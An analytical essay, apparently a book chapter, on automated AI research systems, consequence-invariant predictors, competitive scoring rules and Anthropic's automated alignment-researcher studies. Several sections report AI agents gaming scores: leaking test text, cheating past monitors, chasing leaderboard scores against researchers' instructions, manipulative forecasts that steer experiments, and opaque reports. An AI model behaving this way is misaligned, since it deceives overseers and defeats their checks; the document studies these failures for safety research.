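After the Stanford studies of research plans, Si, Hashimoto and others automated the execution. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system in which a language model, the ideator, writes ideas in ordinary language. An implementer turns each idea into code, a scheduler finds free computers, and a worker runs the job and uploads the results.

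The implementer is also a language model, so the executor is only partly a narrow tool. For each idea, the implementer writes ten candidate edits to an existing program and gets up to two chances to repair any that can't be inserted. The system runs the first edit that can be inserted, without checking that it does what the idea describes. The team counts a run as complete if it produces a valid score, so a completed run may have tested something other than the idea.

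For one task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran to completion when it implemented them itself, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented them. A model trained on those results would learn partly which ideas are good and partly which ideas its executor can implement.

The team gave the system two tasks. The first was to improve a method for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, within a fixed time. The second was to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters.

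Before retraining anything, the team tried a search similar to AlphaEvolve's. Each round included both variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline and new ideas meant to differ from earlier ones. A round had 50 ideas for the first task and 80 for the second.

| Task | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
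| Time to train the small model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics comes from students on a Stanford course, and the training time comes from a public contest in which experts compete to train the model fastest. The 0.6-point lead over the best student means little, because the system chose its best idea from hundreds using the same questions that produced the final score. The 21-point gain over the baseline is much too large for this selection to explain.

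The winning idea in mathematics also changed only existing settings, so an ordinary optimiser could in principle have found it. The best idea for the training-time task changed both the model's design and its settings.

GPT-5 did clearly better on the second task when it saw earlier results than when the team sampled the same number of ideas and took the best. In the cloning study, by contrast, most of the gain came from a step that used no feedback.

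The team then used the scores as rewards to retrain an ideator, the open model Qwen3-30B. The reward was an idea's accuracy for the mathematics task and 1 divided by its final error for the small model, so a lower error gave a higher reward. Ideas that failed to run received zero reward. Each round of training tested 256 ideas on 256 graphics processors for the mathematics task, or 128 ideas on 1,024 processors for the small model.

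The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of the mathematics task and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of the other task. The best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. In the second task, the ideator increasingly proposed two simple changes, altering how the model rescales its internal values and averaging its saved versions. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

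The average may have risen without the ideas getting better. On the second task, the unmodified program would have earned about 0.307. If every completed run had only matched that score, the average would still have risen from 0.194 to 0.246, because 80% of the ideas ran instead of 63%. The team gives a similar explanation, that ideas following longer reasoning failed more often and the model's reasoning became shorter as training went on.

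This is a poor outcome for a laboratory that wants to learn. The 119th test of two familiar changes reduces uncertainty very little, but it receives as much reward as the first. A difficult idea that might settle an important question usually receives no reward, because the executor can't get it to run.

During development, the search also produced several proposals that cheated. The task was to train a model to predict the next piece of text, and these proposals changed the model so that it could see that text in advance. In response, the team froze the test settings and made the final test reveal one piece of text at a time. For the mathematics task, they kept the scoring code in a separate file that the executor could not open or change.

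Under an information-gain score, such a leak would score no higher than a forged result, at least if the predictor understood the leak. Here the reward was the test score itself, so the leak produced a very high reward.

Retraining a model on the results of its proposals directly violates consequence-invariant training, because it rewards the model for what happened after someone ran them. A Scientist AI could learn from the same experiments only if their results were included as observations in a later training run.

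Retraining also moves part of the goal from readable code into the model's weights, which people can't read. In the score-swapping test, editing AlphaEvolve's evaluation function changes its goal immediately. After 68 rounds of rewards, however, the retrained ideator would probably keep making its two most common proposals even if the team switched to a different score, at least until further training changed its output.

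### Whether "agent" is just a label

Someone could object that the distinction between a harmless predictor and part of an agent is only a matter of naming. The same predictor, with the same weights, can answer one question from a scientist or be called by a program that queries it ten thousand times and runs every experiment it recommends. On this view, the two cases differ in how people use the answers, and calling the predictor "non-agentic" is little evidence of safety because anyone can quickly add the missing loop.

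Running such a program has become easier. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source programs in the style of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Users typically need to supply a model and an evaluation function.

LawZero's researchers accept much of this. Bengio and colleagues warned that repeated queries could turn a predictor into an agent, and wanted a design with no persistent recurrence inside or outside the model. The predictor in the 2026 paper has no memory of earlier queries, which makes it harder for it to carry out a strategy over many answers. But a user could give any predictor such a memory by attaching a database like AlphaEvolve's.

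The 2026 paper also says its guarantees don't prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent, and it leaves the safety of such systems for later work. It does require that when a learned component selects tools, the component aims to fit the data better rather than to produce effects in the world. A loop like AlphaEvolve's, which chooses whatever raises an outside score, would not meet that condition.

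Their reply to the objection is about training. Suppose two systems run the same loop, one with a consequence-invariant predictor and the other with a model that was rewarded whenever its proposals raised the score. An engineer asks each whether shutting the loop down tonight would lose anything important. The predictor's training never favoured one answer over another because of what the engineer might do next. The rewarded model may have learned that answers which keep the loop running tend to be followed by more reward. Both may give the same honest answer, but the engineer has more reason to doubt the rewarded model's.

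Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line. Within limits, the chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor assigns to it, so the forecasts are self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the counter to 5 by giving "right" the higher probability when the counter was below 5 and "left" the higher probability when it was above.

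A fully consequence-invariant predictor can't steer a counter to 5, because it has to treat mirror-image futures alike. If it pulls right when the counter is at −3, it has to pull left just as hard at 3, but steering to 5 requires pulling right at both. According to the paper, the rule still allows steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has. An AlphaEvolve-style loop removes the protection by design, because its score is meant to rank 5 above −5.

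The objection and the reply are both correct. The system as a whole is dangerous if the loop's score is harmful, however the predictor was trained. The predictor's training determines whether to expect a second, hidden goal in addition to the one in the code. A laboratory would therefore have to check both the score and the training.

Being able to read the goal is also a limited safeguard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. They could read the evaluation function throughout, but needed that long to make it match what they meant. The text leak in the retraining project was a similar gap between the written goal and the intended one.

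### Forecasts for experiments that nobody runs

In each round of the loop, the predictor forecasts the results of many possible experiments, but the software runs only one, so the other forecasts are never tested. If someone trains the predictor to be accurate on the experiments that do run, it can improve its score by steering the laboratory towards experiments that are easy to predict.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains this with an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Applied to experiments, the example is a laboratory that can try training method A, which has a 50% chance of working, or method B, which has a 25% chance. The laboratory runs whichever has the better forecast, then scores the predictor by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0.

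If the predictor forecasts honestly, the laboratory runs A and the predictor's average score is −1. If it understates A's chance as 20%, the laboratory instead runs B, for which the predictor gave an honest 25%, and its average score rises to −0.81. The laboratory doesn't discover the false forecast because it never runs A. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the laboratory always chooses the option with the best forecast.

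The problem is worse for a laboratory that chooses experiments by information gain, since informative experiments tend to have uncertain results. Experiment X, the stricter fine-tuning comparison, comes out positive half the time and yields 0.53 bits, but an honest forecast for it scores −1 on average. An invented experiment Z comes out positive 98% of the time under the imitation theory and 90% under the approval theory. It yields only about 0.02 bits, but an honest forecast for it scores −0.33 on average. A predictor that optimized its score would forecast that X comes out positive half the time under both theories. X would then appear to yield no information, and the laboratory would run Z.

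Hudson notes that a predictor could come to manipulate people without anyone programming it to, if it learns to search for answers with high expected scores or if developers keep the models that turn out most accurate in use.

Hudson's remedy is to have at least two predictors compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, the first one's final score is

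*S*₁ = *s*(*p*₁) − *s*(*p*₂)

where *s* is an ordinary accuracy score, such as the logarithm above, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two forecasts for the experiment that the laboratory ran. An easy experiment raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the laboratory towards it.

The laboratory also needs a rule for choosing when the forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main version, it takes the more favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. By the theorem, honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can do better by changing only its own answer. In every equilibrium, the laboratory also picks the option it would pick if it knew the true probabilities.

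The proof uses the fact that every predictor's average score in equilibrium is zero. Suppose both predictors claim that method A has a 20% chance of working. If either one switched to the honest 50%, the laboratory would run A, and that predictor would beat its rival by about 0.32 on average. Since that is more than zero, the shared lie can't be an equilibrium. Exaggeration fails similarly, because if one predictor oversells a bad option and the laboratory takes it, the other can win by reporting the truth about that option.

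Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can do so. If that is right, developers shouldn't expect training for accuracy to produce honest forecasts about alternatives by default.

The theorem assumes that the predictors all know the same true probabilities, which two models with different training data will not. It also gives only a weak incentive for honesty about options that the laboratory doesn't take. A predictor gains nothing by lying about them, but a small lie doesn't hurt it either. A large lie is riskier, because a rival might exploit it by getting the laboratory to choose that option. A different rule, which picks an option on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one, in theory makes honesty strictly best for all options. With even slight noise in the forecasts, though, that rule chooses almost at random.

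Information gain raises another difficulty because it also depends on what each theory predicts, while the theorem covers a laboratory that chooses between forecasts of results. The laboratory sees whether X came out positive, not which theory is true, so it can't directly score the claim that X would be positive 90% of the time under the imitation theory. Competition should discourage lies about how often X comes out positive overall. But the lie that makes X look worthless leaves that rate at 50%, so scoring the overall forecast would not catch it even if the laboratory ran X.

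Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the predictor benefit from influencing the choice. Without competition, the predictor became more accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the quality of the choices improved. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour that a predictor had already learned. These results support the theory, but they provide little evidence about a large model forecasting real training runs because the artificial world was so small.

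In the same experiments, Hudson tried preventing a forecast's effect on the choice from influencing training. The result was almost the same as having a predictor compete with an exact copy of itself. Consequence-invariant training also relies on blocking this influence, so the result is some evidence in its favour. However, it is hard to combine with zero-sum scoring, which rewards predictors according to the results of experiments that their own forecasts helped to select. Bengio and colleagues rule out that kind of feedback.

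Without such rewards, training does not favor deliberately false predictions of X, but the predictions can still be wrong. If the predictor overrates an experiment, the laboratory runs it and the result can correct later predictors, but nobody runs an experiment it underrates, so that mistake may last for years. A laboratory could catch some of these mistakes by choosing, say, one experiment in 20 at random from a list people have already judged safe, running it, and adding the result to the next predictor's training data.

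## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: agents that run their own experiments

AlphaEvolve's software controls when to ask its model for an idea and what to do with the answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), left those decisions to the models. Nine agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. They proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, read the results and chose what to try next. The Scientist AI is meant to make such agents unnecessary, so their results give a rough idea of what a laboratory gives up when people or narrow tools run its experiments.

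### A research problem with a single score

The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The weak model, or teacher, had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model, or student, had 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the student learned from those judgements, which were often wrong.

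The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student that scored 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. Each had an isolated workspace, ready-made code for training models, and the researchers' versions of the four methods. The agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code. A remote server kept the correct answers and returned a PGR for each set of predictions an agent submitted. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from.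 Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

The agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including computing. The study doesn't give the researchers' hours, but two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its follow-up study, they would cost $16,800. So the agents may not have been much cheaper than the people, but they did far more work in fewer days.

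The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 reflects more than execution, because the people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had about seven times as many hours. Still, some of what the agents found looks like the result of patient trial and error. One of the researchers' four methods trained the student only on labels that the teacher was confident about. An agent trained first on the more confident half of the labels, then continued on the full dataset at half the learning rate, and scored 0.68. Specifying this change would take one line, but finding it requires running many experiments.

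### How well the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

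A test on a production model was less successful. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, while another had reached 0.93. The test therefore shows little about whether the best method would work at that scale.

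It also shows what can happen when a new executor takes over a method. The method needed Claude's own opinion of which reply was better, but the team asked for it only as a single letter, A or B. The signal was too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, and they mention other ways of asking that they didn't try but that an agent with a few more days might have.

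### What a fixed workflow costs

During development, Wen and colleagues gave some agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat. These agents did worse than agents without one. This matters for the Scientist AI because a predictor that hands its specifications to a fixed executor follows a similar workflow.

The main problem with the fixed workflow was that the agents couldn't adapt its steps to the idea. Some ideas depend on an untested assumption, and the workflow made agents go straight to full training. Agents that were free to choose their own steps usually tested the assumption first with a small experiment.

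Running a pilot first can save a lot of computing time. Suppose a full training run takes ten hours, a pilot takes one, and the assumption behind an idea turns out to be true three times in ten. If only ideas that pass the pilot get a full run, each idea takes an average of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 hours, so 100 hours of computing would cover 25 ideas instead of ten.

A narrow tool could make the same saving if the specification included the pilot and a score it had to exceed before the tool continued. A predictor that compared experiments by information gained per hour would probably recommend the pilot anyway. So a better-designed workflow would avoid this part of the loss.

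Unexpected failures are harder to plan for. Wen and colleagues give the example of a run that fails because the updates to the model grow out of control. A search like AlphaEvolve's receives only the poor score and may abandon the whole line of research. An agent can read the training log, change the settings and run the job again. In the deception experiment, this could show whether a poor result was evidence against the imitation theory or was caused by a learning rate that was too high.

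People can make the same repair, but they take longer. The training runs in the study took up to two hours. If each run takes two hours and depends on the one before, an agent that needs only a few minutes to choose the next run can finish nearly 12 a day. A person who works eight hours and needs half an hour between runs can finish three during the day and leave a fourth running in the evening. That person would need about 15 days to do what the agent does in five. A narrow tool can start many jobs at once, but that doesn't help when each job can't be specified until the last one has finished.

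Another finding from development applies even more directly to a predictor. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress than when they developed their own ideas along the way. A few popular approaches dominated the pool. Many of its ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and agents choosing ideas as they went would have noticed this early. The Scientist AI's experiment generator is designed to propose a varied set of experiments, so it might avoid the first problem. It would still need some way to cancel the rest of a batch when the early results were poor.

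Wen and colleagues report these findings as patterns from development runs, without scores, and say that they did not validate them at full scale. Anthropic claims in its summary that too much structure hurt progress badly, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The agents were also trying to raise a score. A fixed procedure may be less of a hindrance to someone deciding between two theories, because the value of the comparison depends on keeping most of the details the same.

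### Ten alignment failures under stricter rules

Anthropic's own follow-up gives another reason for caution, because its agents worked under a fixed procedure and did well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Every attempt went through the same steps:

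1. The agent reads a shared survey of earlier research and the scores so far, and picks a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which the software freezes before there are any results.
3. Other copies of Claude check that the code obeys the rules and matches the paper.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on test questions that the agent never sees.

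Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that produced no improvement on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had worked on. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

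So agents can work well inside a fixed procedure. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with agents that had no procedure, and the procedure allowed more freedom than a narrow tool would give a predictor. The agents could write any training code that obeyed the rules, and each attempt could build on everyone's earlier results. In a test on sycophancy, preventing the agents from reading one another's results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each condition was run only once. There was also less need for small pilot runs, because each training run took only half an hour.

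The study's human baseline is closer to the division of labour that LawZero proposes, because people in effect took the predictor's role and the study's team carried out their specifications. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The team carried out every idea faithfully with three random seeds, and the researchers could not revise their ideas afterwards.

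The best human idea for jailbreaks closed 10% of the gap, while the agents' best method closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour for each of the five agents, that is about $128 in model fees, excluding the cost of graphics processors, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

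Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't iterate. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflates it, as with the top scores in the cloning study. If chance gave the scores a standard deviation of 3 points, a number invented for illustration, luck could add about 8 points to the best one. That is more than half of the 14-point lead on sycophancy but only about a seventh of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

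The team also gave the same 30 ideas to new groups of agents and told them to carry out the idea faithfully and then improve on it. These runs did about as well as runs in which agents chose their own direction. Many of the human ideas had scored almost nothing when someone ran them once, so most of the gain seems to come from being able to try again. But the agents could drop an idea after giving it a fair try, so the study can't show how often they repaired an idea rather than replacing it.

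Chen and colleagues also worked with a model closer to production than the April study did. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But the score came from the same automated audit the agent had been trying to score better on, and Anthropic's normal training has to do much more than fix these ten failures.

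### The executor's stake in the score

In both studies, some agents raised their scores without solving the problem the researchers had set, and the researchers disqualified the cases they found. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of this cheating, and extra safeguards did not end it. In the August study, a monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). One of these reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported result. The monitor used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the model tends to overlook.

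The score can be misleading even without cheating. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

The check on general abilities had a similar weakness. It rejected a method only if the drop on a test was clearly larger than the uncertainty, which for instruction-following meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten also lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop is conclusive, but if the methods had no real effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Several comparisons share a starting model, so the actual chance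 is higher, though a real loss of ability is still the more likely explanation.

People may not notice when agents stop doing research and start just trying to raise their score, judging by logs from a different AI safety group. That group ran teams of four to six Claude agents, usually for about 16 hours, with a leaderboard that everyone could see. At intervals, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A second model then judged how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

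In one run, several agents pursued the score for its own sake, according to the logs, though the researcher in charge thought that all of them had stayed focused on the task. In another, the agents had to improve a blog post that a language model graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to return to doing good research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to get the highest score.

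In the group's most successful run, the agents were training a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive later training. They reached the top score almost at once, which left the score no longer useful, so they devised harder tests of their own and used these to find a better method. A repeat of the run went much the same way. This is only one task, but it suggests that the trouble comes partly from the score and not just from using agents. As that run went on, though, the agents described their work in increasingly strange language, which made even good research hard for people to check.

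Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes two ways to decide whether to believe a piece of work. One is to examine the output, as an expert might by working through the claims in a physics textbook. The other is to examine the process that produced it, including the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements use both. For example, a manager's checks on an employee's code may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so the checks are enough only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee.

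A narrow tool's process is easy to judge because someone can read its rules. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the job properly. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, so people have to examine their output more carefully.

An experiment can be less informative when the agent running it has a stake in the result. Suppose an agent earns more for a positive result from experiment X and turns one in five negative results into a positive one (an invented rate). This produces false positives, whereas the earlier script fault produced false negatives, and it also cuts the value of X from 0.53 bits to 0.34.

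If the agent runs three times as many different experiments as a person, the laboratory still learns nearly twice as much per day, assuming it knows how often the agent interferes. That rate could change as soon as somebody altered the task or the safeguards, so records of past runs would be a poor guide to it, though they are a much better guide to how often a robot drops a plate.

A laboratory could try to use an agent without giving it this stake. In both Anthropic studies, the agents that proposed the methods also ran them and were trying to get a high score. If a predictor proposes X, the executor need not have any reason to prefer one result over the other. The laboratory could judge the executor only on whether the run matched the specification, and have a separate program score the results, as in the August study. An agent that has learned to finish tasks might still report an incomplete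 run as complete, but it would have less reason to favour one theory. Neither study tested an agent under these conditions.

Both studies also used problems that suit agents unusually well. Carlsmith calls this kind of research "number go up", because the main question is whether a measurement improved. Finding out why chat models deceive is closer to what he calls normal science, where people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret its result. Without a single score, the agents would have no quick way to tell which attempts to build on, so their speed advantage would probably be smaller.

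### When checking takes longer than running

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, published in July 2026, argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. It finds that this gap is growing in most sciences. It describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, in which Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist suggested three drugs and the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two. Two of the agent's drugs worked in tests on living human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. Someone had to grow the cells and test all five drugs to find this out.

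Google DeepMind treats mathematics and computer science as partial exceptions, since a computer can do much of the checking. Experiments on AI look like another exception, because training a model doesn't involve waiting for cells to grow. Rerunning all 1,601 attempts from the August study would take about 800 hours of training on one graphics processor, or less than two days on 20 of them.

But rerunning a method does not show that it did what the researchers wanted. If a person spent an hour on each attempt's paper and code, reviewing every attempt would take 40 working weeks. A laboratory would normally read only the most promising attempts, but then it would miss good ideas that scored badly because of a bug. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. They expect that to change if agents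 trained only for results start producing methods that people can't follow.

Having people or narrow tools run the experiments limits this backlog, but only because fewer experiments get done. A predictor could help even in a laboratory where agents run the experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether a method will work before anyone runs it, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. The predictor could also pick out surprising results for people to check first, so that they look at a result it had given a 2% chance before one it had given a 90% chance.

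People at Anthropic are already struggling to keep up with the agents' output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can achieve.

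Anthropic is nevertheless giving agents more of its research to run. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work as of August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

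Outside evidence supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that it attributed much of the increase to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check the estimate and have to decide how far to trust METR's process.
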